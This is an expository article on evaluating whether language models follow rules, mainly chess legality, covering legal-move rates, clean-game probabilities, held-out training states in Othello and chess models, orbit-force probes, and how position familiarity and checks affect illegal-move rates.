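If the tester uses separate chess positions, every model faces the same test, and the tester can include plenty of pins and checks. In a whole game, the model's own moves affect which positions it faces, so two models may face tests of different difficulty. Whole games are still useful for testing whether a model can keep making legal moves throughout a game.

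The legal-move rate from whole games can be too high if an illegal move ends the game. Suppose a model never makes an illegal move in its first 20 turns, then makes one on 10% of its turns. Over full 40-move games, 95% of its moves would be legal. If each game stops at the first illegal move, the tester sees fewer of the later turns and measures about 97%.

Retries raise the figure too. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) allowed a model up to three attempts at each step of its turn. If a model's moves are legal 99% of the time and a second attempt is as reliable as the first, both attempts fail only once in 10,000 turns. Real retries aren't independent, though, because a model that is wrong about the board may repeat its mistake, or the feedback may correct it. In *LLM CHESS*, the message after an illegal move included the whole position in FEN, so a retry could give the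 model information it didn't have the first time.

The first-attempt rate is therefore the better measure of how well a model follows the rules unaided. The rate after retries is more relevant if people will use the model with a rules checker.

### Supplying the list of legal moves

If the prompt lists the legal moves, the model only has to copy one, so an illegal move suggests that it has trouble following instructions. Comparing results with and without the list shows how much difficulty the model has working out which moves are legal, as long as nothing else changes.

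Kolasani and colleagues made this comparison with two reasoning models set to low effort. The models played Black against an opponent that made random legal moves. In the standard version, the models saw no earlier moves but could ask for a diagram of the board or a list of legal moves before moving. The scores below are the percentage of games won plus half the percentage drawn, based on 30 games per setting.

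| Setting | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: diagram and list on request | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| List always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Diagram and list always in the prompt | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| FEN instead of the diagram, list on request | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| FEN instead of the diagram, no list | 36.7 | 86.7 |

When the researchers removed the list, they also switched from the board diagram to FEN, because the diagram doesn't show whether a player may castle or capture en passant. With both changes, o4-mini rose from 73.3 in the standard version to 86.7. The paper's main text concludes that some models may be better off relying on their own reasoning, but the new board format may also have contributed to the rise.

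The fairer comparison, in the paper's appendix, is between the two FEN settings. Removing the list lowers o4-mini's score by about 8 points and Grok 3 Mini's by about 27. With 30 games in each setting, o4-mini's drop is about two and a half games and could easily be chance. Grok 3 Mini's drop is about twice its standard error, which is reasonable evidence that it relied on the list.

The table also shows that o4-mini gained 20 points when the list was in the prompt from the start, so part of its problem in the standard version was with using the available tools rather than with chess. Because the scores are for whole games, the list may have helped by drawing attention to good moves as well as by preventing illegal ones. A more direct test would compare legal-move rates on the same positions with and without the list.

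### From legal moves to clean games

A small error rate matters more over a whole game. If each move is legal with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* moves are all legal is *p<sup>n</sup>*. A model whose moves are legal 99% of the time would make 40 legal moves in a row in about 67% of its games (0.99<sup>40</sup>). At 99.9%, it would do so in about 96%.

*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* is a leaderboard of language models that play chess against engines and each other. It reports how often each model's first attempt at a move is legal. The models receive both the position and the earlier moves. The last column below gives the formula's value for three of the leaderboard's results from November 2026.

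| Model and reasoning setting | Games | Legal on first attempt | Implied clean games over 40 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 13 | 99.8% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 61 | 99.5% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 11 | 98.2% | 48% |

Current models therefore make very few illegal moves, but some may still make one in a large share of their games. The samples are too small to rank these three with confidence. If Gemini 4 Carbon's 13 games averaged 40 moves each, its rate comes from about one illegal move.

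The formula also assumes that errors are spread evenly across games. Suppose a model makes 40 illegal moves in 100 games of 40 moves, a rate of 1%. If the errors fall at random, about 33 games will contain at least one. If the model instead makes four illegal moves in each of ten games, the other 90 will be clean. The tester should count clean games directly where possible.

A model that makes no illegal moves in 500 independent trials could still have a true error rate of about 0.6%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no errors is 0.994<sup>500</sup>, or about 5%, which is the usual cut-off for a 95% upper limit. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit. An error rate of 0.6% would put an illegal move in about one 40-move game in five, so 500 legal moves don't show that a model can reliably finish a game. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials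 without an error. These limits apply only to positions like those in the test, and 500 moves from a dozen games provide less evidence than one move from each of 500 games.

### ChessBench's coherence score

ChessBench, a different benchmark from that leaderboard, combines the two kinds of rate in one *coherence* score:

coherence = share of moves that are legal × share of games with no illegal move

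If 99% of a model's moves are legal and 80% of its games contain no illegal moves, its coherence is 0.99 × 0.80, or 0.792. Since neither share can be above 1, each must be at least as high as the coherence score. A score of 0.915 therefore means that at most 8.5% of games contained an illegal move.

The score usually also gives a lower limit on the share of games with an illegal move. Illegal moves occur only in games that aren't clean. As long as those games are no longer than average, the share of legal moves is at least as high as the share of clean games, so the share of clean games can't exceed the square root of the coherence score. For a score of 0.915, the square root is about 0.957, so at least 4.3% of games contained an illegal move.

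*ChessBench* (2026), a July commentary by the AI model Claude, gives coherence scores of 0.915 for GPT-5.4, 0.890 for GPT-5.5 and 0.810 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores are second-hand and predate the models in the table above. At most 8.5%, 11% and 19% of games, respectively, included an illegal move. *ChessBench* treats illegal moves as direct evidence that a model has lost track of the board, though they can have other causes. It also assumes, without measuring, that people who know the rules would score about 1.

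*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) also uses the name "ChessBench" for an unrelated dataset of 10 million games.

### Legal moves with no purpose

A player who chooses legal moves at random has a perfect legal-move rate. Some language models have come close to playing like this. In LLM Chess, where models can request a list of legal moves, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o lost no games by failing to follow instructions, but it drew 90% of its games against a random opponent and won only 3.3%. Its games averaged 195 moves, counting each side's separately, and the limit was 200. Qwen2.5-Max drew 96.7% of its games and won none.

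Later models overcame this weakness. OpenAI's o3, at medium effort, won all 30 of its games in the same test, and Saplin's project page, *LLM Chess*, describes the tests against a random opponent as saturated by the reasoning models of 2025. Stronger opponents reveal more, and *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models in over 800 games, found that none could beat Maia-1100, an engine that plays at the level of a human amateur. That result no longer describes the best models. By November 2026, the Lichess-style leaderboard rated 20 model configurations above Maia-1100, although some of those ratings came from only a few games.

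The leaderboard also shows that models with the same legal-move rate can differ greatly in playing strength. Gemini 3 Pro (51 games) and GPT-5.2 (62 games), both set to high reasoning, each made a legal move on the first attempt 99.7% of the time. But their ratings were 1963 and 1072, a gap at which the higher-rated player would be expected to win almost every game.

Testers can also use a chess engine to measure the quality of legal moves. *Centipawn loss* is how much worse a move is than the engine's best move, in hundredths of a pawn. Kolasani and colleagues converted engine scores into estimated chances of winning and called a move a blunder if it lowered that chance by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31.3% of its moves, and o4-mini at medium effort on 4.2%.

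A high legal-move rate also means little when the rules forbid very little, because even a guesser will nearly always make legal moves. The tester should work out how well a simple guesser would do on the same positions and measure the model's improvement over that baseline. If a model averages 97% legal moves on positions where a player who ignores pins averages 85%, it has avoided 80% of that player's errors (12 of 15 percentage points).

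### Checking plans and written regulations

Other domains can have exact checkers too. In automated planning, the tester specifies what must be true before each action and what the action changes. A *plan validator*, such as VAL, starts from the initial state and steps through the model's plan. It checks that each action's conditions hold, updates the state, and after the last action checks whether the plan has reached its goal.

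Suppose block A is on block B, and the goal is to have B on A. A plan that begins by picking up B fails at the first step, because a block must have nothing on top of it to be picked up. A correct plan takes A off B, puts A on the table, picks up B and puts it on A. A plan that repeatedly picks up A and puts it down again breaks no rules, but it fails the final check because B doesn't end up on A.

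In 2024, Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati tested OpenAI's o1-preview on block-stacking problems like this. The model solved nearly all of the standard problems, but fewer than a quarter of a set that needed at least 20 steps. A single wrong step can ruin a plan, so longer plans are harder for the same reason that long clean games are. However, a validator can approve a plan that wouldn't work if its description of the domain leaves out a relevant fact, such as that a block is too heavy to lift.

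Compliance with written regulations is harder to check because someone first has to turn the regulations into a program. Testers usually do this for a limited set of cases and compare the model's answer with the program's. RuleArena, which Ruiwen Zhou and colleagues released in 2024, sets problems about airline baggage fees, income tax and player transactions in the NBA, the American basketball league, and supplies the relevant regulations with each problem. Models of the time, including GPT-4o, often confused similar rules and sometimes got the arithmetic wrong even after choosing the right ones.

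A tester can sort these errors much as a chess program sorts illegal moves, by choosing cases carefully. For example, an airline might charge €60 extra for a bag over 23 kg and €80 extra for one over 158 cm, but only the larger charge if both apply. For a bag of 25 kg and 160 cm, the correct charge is €80. An answer of €140 suggests that the model missed the exception, while €60 suggests that it missed the size rule or chose the smaller charge. A bag of 25 kg and 150 cm would be a much less informative test, because a model could correctly answer €60 without knowing the size rule or the exception.

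## Unseen situations when the tester controls the training data

A high legal-move rate is hard to interpret when the training data are secret, because the data may include the test positions. In the cleanest form of novel-state probe, testers remove this doubt by training a model themselves. They delete every example of a chosen class of states from the training data, train the model on the rest, and test it on the deleted states.

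### Othello with a quarter of the games removed

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on records of games. The records listed only the squares in the order they were played, not the board or the rules. The researchers then gave the model the start of an unseen game and checked whether the move it rated most likely was legal.

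| Training data | Illegal moves |
|---|---|
| None | 93.29% |
| About 112,000 championship games | 5.17% |
| 20 million random legal games | 0.01% |
| 20 million random legal games, none opening with C5 | 0.02% |

The untrained model's results show that guessing rarely produces a legal move in Othello, so guessing can't explain the low error rates. The model trained on championship games did worse, but it had far fewer games to learn from, and good players avoid many legal moves. The comparison can't show which of these mattered more.

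The last row is the novel-state probe. Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. Those games make up a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate barely changed. Even if only a quarter of the test games opened with C5 and every error fell in those games, the model would have been wrong on just 0.08% of their moves, so it can't have been repeating memorised games.

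Removing sequences of moves doesn't remove all the boards they lead to, so the test rules out less than it may seem to. In chess, 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 and 1. Nf3 e5 2. e4 put the same pieces on the same squares, so a tester who deleted every game starting with 1. e4 would leave that position in the data. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Othello's four opening moves are also mirror images or rotations of one another, so the missing games contained the same kinds of position as the rest. To test a model on new kinds of position, the tester has to remove boards from the training data.

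### Chess boards with too many queens

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) removed some boards from the training data. They trained a model with 270 million parameters on chess positions that Ruoss and colleagues had collected from 10 million online games, with each position labelled with the best move according to the engine Stockfish. The model received every position in FEN, so it didn't have to track the game, and it could answer with any of 1,968 moves, legal or not.

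A pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes another piece, usually a queen, so a player can end up with three queens, or with two bishops on squares of the same colour. The researchers deleted all boards where a player had more pieces of one type than normal or had bishops on squares of the same colour, about 2.5 million out of 528 million. The remaining training data still included hundreds of millions of boards with queens, but never more than one queen per player.

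They tested the model on two familiar sets of positions and six unseen ones. The Chess960 set had 959 boards, and each of the others had 1,000. Chess960 is a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, keeping the bishops on opposite colours and the king between the rooks. The last two columns compare the model's move with Stockfish's choices.

| Test set | Legal | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
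|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Familiar positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Unseen puzzles (extra pieces or same-coloured bishops) | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Starting positions shuffled without restrictions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
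| Crowds of knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The model can't have memorised these boards, yet it made legal moves on the great majority of them. This is good evidence that it had learned how pieces move in general, not only in the combinations it had seen.

The model's 96.5% score on the shuffled starting positions of Chess960 is weaker evidence than the rest, because it mostly reflects a habit of moving pawns. Every pawn can move one or two squares forward however the back row is arranged, so a model that always pushed the same pawn would score 100%. This model moved the c2 or d2 pawn two squares forward 695 times. By the paper's count, its first moves included 851 pawn moves and 74 knight moves. The remaining 34 answers match the number of illegal moves implied by its score, so the model broke the rules in 34 of the 108 cases where it moved something other than a pawn, or nearly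 a third.

The researchers built the last set to find the model's limits. Each board has 2 to 4 white rooks and 3 to 15 white knights against a lone black king. A lone king can't pin or check anything, so White's illegal moves must be more basic errors, such as landing on its own piece or moving its king next to Black's. The 9.8% error rate therefore suggests that the model followed even the simplest rules less reliably on the boards least like its training data.

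### Why legality and quality need separate scores

On the boards with extra pieces, the model's legal-move rate was 2.8 percentage points lower than on familiar positions, while its agreement with Stockfish's first choice fell from 56.3% to 30.5%. Excluding illegal moves raises the 30.5% only to 31.4%, so nearly all of the fall came from legal moves that differed from Stockfish's choice. The legal-move rate alone would not show this change in play, and a tester who reported only agreement with Stockfish might conclude that the model had forgotten much of the rules.

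Mészáros and colleagues call these two abilities *rule extrapolation*, which is obeying the rules in unfamiliar situations, and *strategy adaptation*, which is finding good moves there. Strategy adaptation is harder to measure, because agreement with an engine depends on how many good moves a position offers. A starting position has many reasonable moves, so a sound choice will often differ from Stockfish's favourite. On a board with nine knights and three rooks, White may have 60 or more legal moves, and many of them win. A player choosing among 60 at random would pick one of Stockfish's top ten about 17% of the time, so the model's 13.8% is no better than chance. But its moves may still have kept the win. Centipawn loss would be a fairer measure, because it doesn't penalise a model for choosing one good move over another.

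The puzzles avoid most of this problem because nearly all of them have a single good move at each step. The model's agreement with Stockfish's first choice fell only from 70.5% to 67.7% on the puzzles, and the share it solved fully fell from 58.8% to 54.7%. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, differences of this size could be chance. So the large fall on the other boards with extra pieces may have less to do with the unfamiliar pieces than with the kind of position, since those boards, unlike the familiar set, come mostly from late in the game. Training a second model on the unfiltered data and testing it on the same boards would show how much of the fall is due to unfamiliarity.

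Whole games showed a similar split between rules and strategy. The model's legal-move rate was 99.92% in standard chess, 99.36% in Chess960 and 95.96% in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black must capture every White piece to win. If errors are independent, the model would make 40 legal moves in a row in about 97%, 77% and 19% of games, respectively. It came third out of six in standard chess against five weakened versions of Stockfish, and last in Horde against weakened versions of a related engine. However, its Chess960 rating on the website Lichess was about the same as its standard rating.

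Some of the model's weak play came from seeing only the current board. It couldn't tell when a position was about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. It drew 41% of its fastest standard games on Lichess.

### Four pinned pieces

On the unseen puzzles, the model made only four illegal moves, and each one moved a pinned piece. In one puzzle, it moved Black's queen off d5, which exposed Black's king to White's queen on b3. The queen would have given checkmate on g2 if it had not been pinned.

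A pinned piece was on the board in 342 of the 1,000 puzzles, so the model's four failures are an error rate of 1.2%. This rate probably makes the model's grasp of pins look better than it was, because in many of those puzzles the best move has nothing to do with the pinned piece, and a model that knew nothing about pins could still find it. The puzzles that test this knowledge are those where moving the pinned piece would be best if it weren't pinned. If only 20 of the 342 were like this, four failures would be an error rate of 20%. A tester can find such puzzles by running an engine that ignores pins and keeping the positions where its top move is illegal.

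### Removing the situations where a rule applies

The extra queens were a new combination of familiar pieces. A more demanding test removes from the training data every situation in which a particular rule applies. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* describes chess models trained only on games without a single check. The researchers then tested the models on pairs of positions, using the same two king moves for both positions in a pair. The first move is legal and the second illegal in one position, and the reverse is true in the other, so a model that always prefers the same move can't be right on both.

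The smallest model, with 9.7 million parameters, preferred the legal move on both boards in 65% of pairs, and a model with 163 million parameters did so in 78%. Models trained on the full data did so in 93% to 97%. The models that saw no checks in training had therefore still learned much of the rule. One likely source is that kings never move onto attacked squares, even in games without checks.

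After the researchers added examples back, the smallest model still handled different kinds of check separately. They trained it on 3,072 replies to checks by knights, which a player can never block by putting a piece in between. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% on other knight checks, but fell from 39% to 35% on checks where blocking was the only legal reply. A model that had learned the general rule, "end the check", should have improved on both.

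The right answer also has to follow from the remaining data. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) removed zero from 10,000 short sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, leaving it only as the last digit of answers like 10. Language models the size of GPT-2 trained on these sums failed on sums that involved zero. Adding 64 examples with zero raised accuracy above 60% for a model first trained on English text without numbers, and adding 1,024 raised it above 90%.

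The failure with zero is much weaker evidence of reciting than a failure with extra queens would be. The training boards show how a queen moves, and a second queen moves the same way. But none of the training sums shows what adding zero does, so a model would have to guess what the symbol means. Zeng and colleagues were interested in that kind of discovery. A tester who wants to know whether a model applies rules it has already seen should first check that a perfect learner could get the answer from the training data.

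### Opponents that look for mistakes

Testing a fixed set of boards can miss rare failures. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* reports a search for them in 24 chess models that the researchers had trained. The models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. The researchers then had each model play against a program that always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply.

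One of the most robust models was trained on 16 million Lichess games. The program provoked an illegal move in just under 39% of games that began with ten moves from the training data, and in 86% of games that began with 60 random moves that weren't in it. Even an opponent that moved at random provoked an illegal move in 50% of the games with random openings, compared with 11% of those with openings from the training data.

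These are percentages of games with at least one illegal move, so they aren't comparable with an error rate per move. The models also received only the list of moves, whereas Mészáros and colleagues supplied the board. A random opening might therefore have made the models lose track of the pieces even if they had learned the rules well.

### Predicting orbits and predicting forces

Testers can also hold out a type of question instead of a type of state. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each training example listed the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals, and the model learned to predict the next position. Its predictions for unseen solar systems had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than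 always guessing the average.

The researchers then asked about something the model had never had to predict, the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law gives the size of this force as

*F* = *G m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*²

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The same law produces the orbits, so a model that used it to predict positions should need few examples to learn to predict forces.

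Vafa and colleagues trained the model further on 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. They repeated this with 10,000 simulated systems and used *symbolic regression*, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law the model's answers followed. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of the answers, and none was Newton's. In one, *F* was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m*<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't depend on distance. As a check, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple program that copies the answers from the most similar known cases. The search recovered Newton's law from all five samples of that program's answers.

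This comparison favored the simple program. A small planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the trained model couldn't work out the size of the force from the positions alone. The researchers partly corrected for this by including two true forces from each test system in the training examples. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and the search again found a wrong formula.

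The researchers ran a smaller test on three general models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from a solar system and ten of the matching forces, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most results were poor. These models can state Newton's law, and within one solar system the masses don't change, so trying a force that falls with the square of the distance would have solved the problem. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the prompt required 450 numbers in one answer, which is itself demanding.

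The orbit model may have failed because training to predict the next item rewards a model only for learning what that prediction requires. Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in Othello too. When they trained Othello models further to output the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The earlier training still helped with new questions, raising one model's accuracy at judging which colour had more discs from 75% to 96%.

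Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the orbit model received coordinates. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to show that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. The researchers could recover the coordinates only roughly from the trained model's internal values for these symbols, with an *R*² of 0.86. A model that represents positions this imprecisely can't work out distances accurately, and the force depends on distance.

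Liu and colleagues trained new models on coordinates given as ordinary numbers, adding some noise so that the models learned to cope with small errors. A model that could see the last 100 positions seemed to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue it, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. The ellipse's dimensions could be recovered almost perfectly from the model's internal activity (*R*² of about 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). In a model that could see only the last two positions, the force could be recovered with an *R*² of about 0.999. This makes sense because two positions give the planet's speed and direction, so the model only has to work out how gravity will change them. The model that saw 100 positions predicted orbits better, so accuracy alone wouldn't have shown which model had represented the force.

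The new models had an easier task, with one planet and a sun whose mass never changed. Liu and colleagues also looked for the force inside their models rather than training them to answer questions about it, so their results don't show that the models would pass the original test. But they do show that a model may fail because of the tester's choices about training, such as how to present the data.

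### From small models to general ones

A tester who controls the training data knows exactly what a model has and hasn't seen, but the models involved are small and usually do only one thing. Mészáros and colleagues trained their chess model only on chess positions with expert answers. General models get most of their chess from text, and they can behave very differently. When Pleiss and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 random positions without a check, it made illegal moves on 87.8% of them. A good result from a specialised model shows that this type of network can learn the rules from suitable data, but it is little evidence of whether a particular general model has done so.

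A specialised model also can't put rules into words. The chess model can't define a pin, so it is impossible to tell from its four errors whether it had learned the rule but failed to apply it. Testing for that gap requires a model that can use language, whose training data is much harder to control.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, tried to do this with a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1931. They tested earlier models of the same kind on programming in Python, a language that didn't exist until decades later. The models had a few example programs and 100 attempts at each problem. They solved a small share of the problems, but every correct program was either a single simple line or a slight change to an example. In the best case, a model had code that shifted each letter five places along the alphabet and had to write code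 to reverse the shift. It changed a plus sign to a minus. This could reflect some understanding of what it means to undo an operation, but with 100 attempts, a lucky one-character change is also plausible.

Keeping later text out of the training data proved difficult. A smaller version of talkie could name Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from that decade, and the 13-billion-parameter version could give some details of the Second World War. Old documents can carry wrong dates or modern introductions, and the filter for the model's 260 billion tokens of text missed some of them. Levine and colleagues are developing better filters, but with a collection that large, even testers who choose the training data can't be certain what it contains.

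## Unseen situations when the training data are secret

The companies that make general models such as GPT-5 and Claude don't publish their training data, so a tester can't remove a class of states from it or check whether it included a particular state. But the tester can estimate how familiar a state is likely to be to the model. This is easier in chess than in most domains, because large databases record how often each position has come up in real games.

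Pleiss and colleagues, whose randomly filled boards appear in earlier examples, used such a database to sort positions by familiarity. Every model they tested made more illegal moves on boards unlike those in human games. But those boards were also unusual in other ways, one of which accounts for nearly all of the illegal moves GPT-5 made with more reasoning.

### Estimating familiarity from a database

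The Lichess Masters database holds more than 2.7 million games played since 1952 by players rated 2200 or higher. Pleiss and colleagues searched it move by move from the starting position, keeping every position that appeared in at least 1,000 games and dropping any line that fell below that number. They stopped at 500 of these *familiar* positions, all from well-known openings.

The *random-move* positions came from playing ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position and discarding any result that was in the database. These 500 boards still look roughly like openings, with most of the pieces present.

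The *random-piece* positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. They exclude boards where the game is already over or where the side that just moved is in check, which the rules don't allow.

A small experiment guided these choices. The researchers simulated 50 games in which both sides chose from Stockfish's three best moves, and they looked up every position in the database. The games soon reached positions that weren't in it, and coverage was lowest around move 30. Coverage rose again from about move 49 because some games were down to seven pieces or fewer, and the researchers counted those positions as covered since computers have solved them all. Positions without coverage had about 20 pieces on average, which is why the random boards have ten extra pieces per side.

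The database is an imperfect guide to what a model has read. Most written records of chess games are lists of moves, so a model may have seen the moves leading to a position thousands of times but rarely or never seen its FEN, which this test supplies. Amateur games may also include positions that never occur in master games.

Pleiss and colleagues argue that sorting mistakes like these would make the measured gap too small. A "random" board that a model had seen should raise its score on the random boards, and a "familiar" board it hadn't seen should lower its score on the familiar ones. The argument is reasonable for sorting mistakes, but it doesn't address other differences between the sets.

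### Illegal moves on the three sets

Each model received a position in FEN and had to give its best move and justify it in up to three sentences. The researchers collected the GPT-5 answers in September and October 2025 and the others in March 2026. They used each model's lowest reasoning setting and also tested GPT-5 at moderate effort. The table gives the share of illegal moves, with the GPT-5 figures calculated from averages and subtotals in the paper.

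| Model and reasoning setting | Familiar | Random moves | Random pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 2.6% | 28.8% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate | 0.2% or less | 0% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

With little or no reasoning, all three models got worse at each step away from familiar positions. A tester who used only openings would have concluded that the models almost never break the rules.

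With moderate reasoning, however, GPT-5 made no illegal moves on the random-move boards, even though none of those boards was in the database. An unfamiliar position alone therefore did not make it break the rules. The small chess model that Mészáros and colleagues trained also made mostly legal moves on boards unlike any in its training data.

### Results from other tests

No one seems to have published results from this three-part test on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6. Two other tests are relevant to unfamiliar positions, but only the second includes a newer model.

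*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had 11 leading models, selected as of February 2026, play full games of chess against each other. Each model saw the current position in FEN notation and all the earlier moves, but no list of legal moves. After an invalid move, it could try again up to three times but wasn't told what was wrong. The best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five, and often more than ten.

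In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that this is partly because models have memorised standard openings. That explanation fits the results of Pleiss and colleagues, but the evidence for it has the same weakness, because later positions are not just less familiar than openings but also different in other ways. For example, one frequent error was failing to answer a check, and checks are rare in the first few moves.

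Epoch AI's chess puzzles come from games that begin with six random moves by each side and continue with Stockfish playing at a randomly chosen strength. The positions appear in no other source. When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, no leading model found the best move in as many as 40% of them. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists a score of 64.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Epoch AI has since released a second version of the test, whose scores are not exactly comparable with those from the first.

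That improvement suggests a limit to another finding by Pleiss and colleagues, that progress slows on unfamiliar positions. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, average centipawn loss fell by 70% on familiar positions, 11% on random-move positions and 6% on random-piece positions. But this comparison used GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, and raising it to moderate reasoning cut its loss on the random-move positions by 85%. The slowdown therefore applies to models that answer almost at once, and is weak evidence about models that have time to work a position out.

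### How much of the gap comes from checks

The king was in check on 270 of the 500 random-piece boards (54.0%), but in only two of the familiar positions (0.4%). When pieces stand on random squares with few pawns in the way, one of them often attacks the king.

A player in check is much less likely to make a legal move by luck. After 1. e4 c5 2. Nf3 d6 3. Bb5+, White's bishop attacks Black's king. Black has 28 moves that fit the way the pieces move, but only four of them end the check: Nc6, Nd7, Bd7 and Qd7. A player who ignored the check and chose at random among the 28 would make a legal move 14% of the time. In the earlier position with the pinned knight, a player who ignored the pin and chose at random would make a legal move 85% of the time.

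GPT-5 with moderate reasoning shows how much this can matter. On the random-piece boards, it made illegal moves in 21.9% of positions with a check and 0.9% of positions without one. Its overall rate is the average of these two, weighted by how common each kind of position is:

0.540 × 21.9% + 0.460 × 0.9% ≈ 12.2%

To estimate its rate if checks had been as rare as in the familiar positions, a tester keeps the two error rates and changes the weights:

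0.004 × 21.9% + 0.996 × 0.9% ≈ 1.0%

So the rate of illegal moves falls from about 12% to about 1% when the share of checks is the same. The remaining 1% comes almost entirely from two illegal moves in 230 positions without a check. With so few errors, the true rate in such positions could be from about 0.1% to 3%. This is very little evidence that unfamiliarity alone made GPT-5 break the rules at this setting.

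Even with the correction, unfamiliarity may still be part of the problem. GPT-5 might answer correctly on almost every familiar check and fail only on strange ones, or it might do just as badly on familiar checks. Two familiar positions with a check are far too few to tell.

### What remains after the correction

Pleiss and colleagues themselves reported the figures for checks, and they have two replies. One is that a gap remains in positions without a check. GPT-4o's illegal-move rate in those positions rose from 32.7% on the random-move boards to 51.7% on the random-piece boards. GPT-3.5 did so badly in them that positions with a check account for only 57% of its illegal moves on random-piece boards, compared with 97% for GPT-5 at moderate reasoning.

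The random-move positions support this reply even more strongly, because only 17 of the 500 had a check. In the positions without one, GPT-5 at minimal reasoning made illegal moves 27.5% of the time, roughly ten times its rate on familiar positions. The paper doesn't give this split for Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Opus 4.6. But even if each had failed all 17 positions with a check, its illegal-move rate on the others would have been 5.0% for Gemini and 14.1% for Claude, compared with 0.2% and 2.2% on familiar positions. Checks therefore can't explain most of this first rise.

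The other reply is that the rules are the same on every board. Checking whether a move is legal takes a fixed procedure and no strategy, so someone who knows the rules may take longer on an unfamiliar board but shouldn't make more illegal moves. Pleiss and colleagues add that the procedure is no harder on their random boards.

That last step is doubtful, because the same rules take more work to apply in some positions than in others. In a quiet opening, most moves that follow a piece's normal pattern are legal. A player in check has to find the attacker and then work out which moves capture it, block it or take the king to safety.

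Models also make more errors on some kinds of move than others. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* found that models trained on random games made most of their illegal moves with kings, while those trained to predict the next move in large collections of real games made most of theirs with pawns. A test set with more exposed kings would be harder for the first group even if its boards were no less familiar.

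The familiar positions may also make the models' knowledge of the rules look better than it is. In an opening, a model could suggest a common move such as ...Nf6 without taking much account of the position, and the move would often be legal. The low error rate there could come from repeating common moves. The higher rate on other boards could then reflect a failure to apply the rules that was present all along, rather than one caused by unfamiliarity.

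Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't isolate the effect of familiarity, and that they had no people attempt the same boards.

### Ratios and differences

A tester also has to choose how to express the gap between familiar and unfamiliar positions. Pleiss and colleagues defined it as a ratio:

*R* = average loss on unfamiliar positions / average loss on familiar positions

A value of 1 means the model does equally well on both. In their main results, the loss is centipawn loss, capped at 1,000, and an illegal move counts as the full 1,000. The table compares GPT-5's results at the two reasoning settings.

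| Reasoning | Familiar | Random pieces | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 51 | 846 | 16.4 | 795 |
| Moderate | 12 | 299 | 25.5 | 287 |

Reasoning widened the gap when measured as a ratio but narrowed it by 64% when measured as a difference. It cut GPT-5's loss by 77% on familiar positions and by 65% on random-piece positions, so the ratio rose even though GPT-5 played far better on both.

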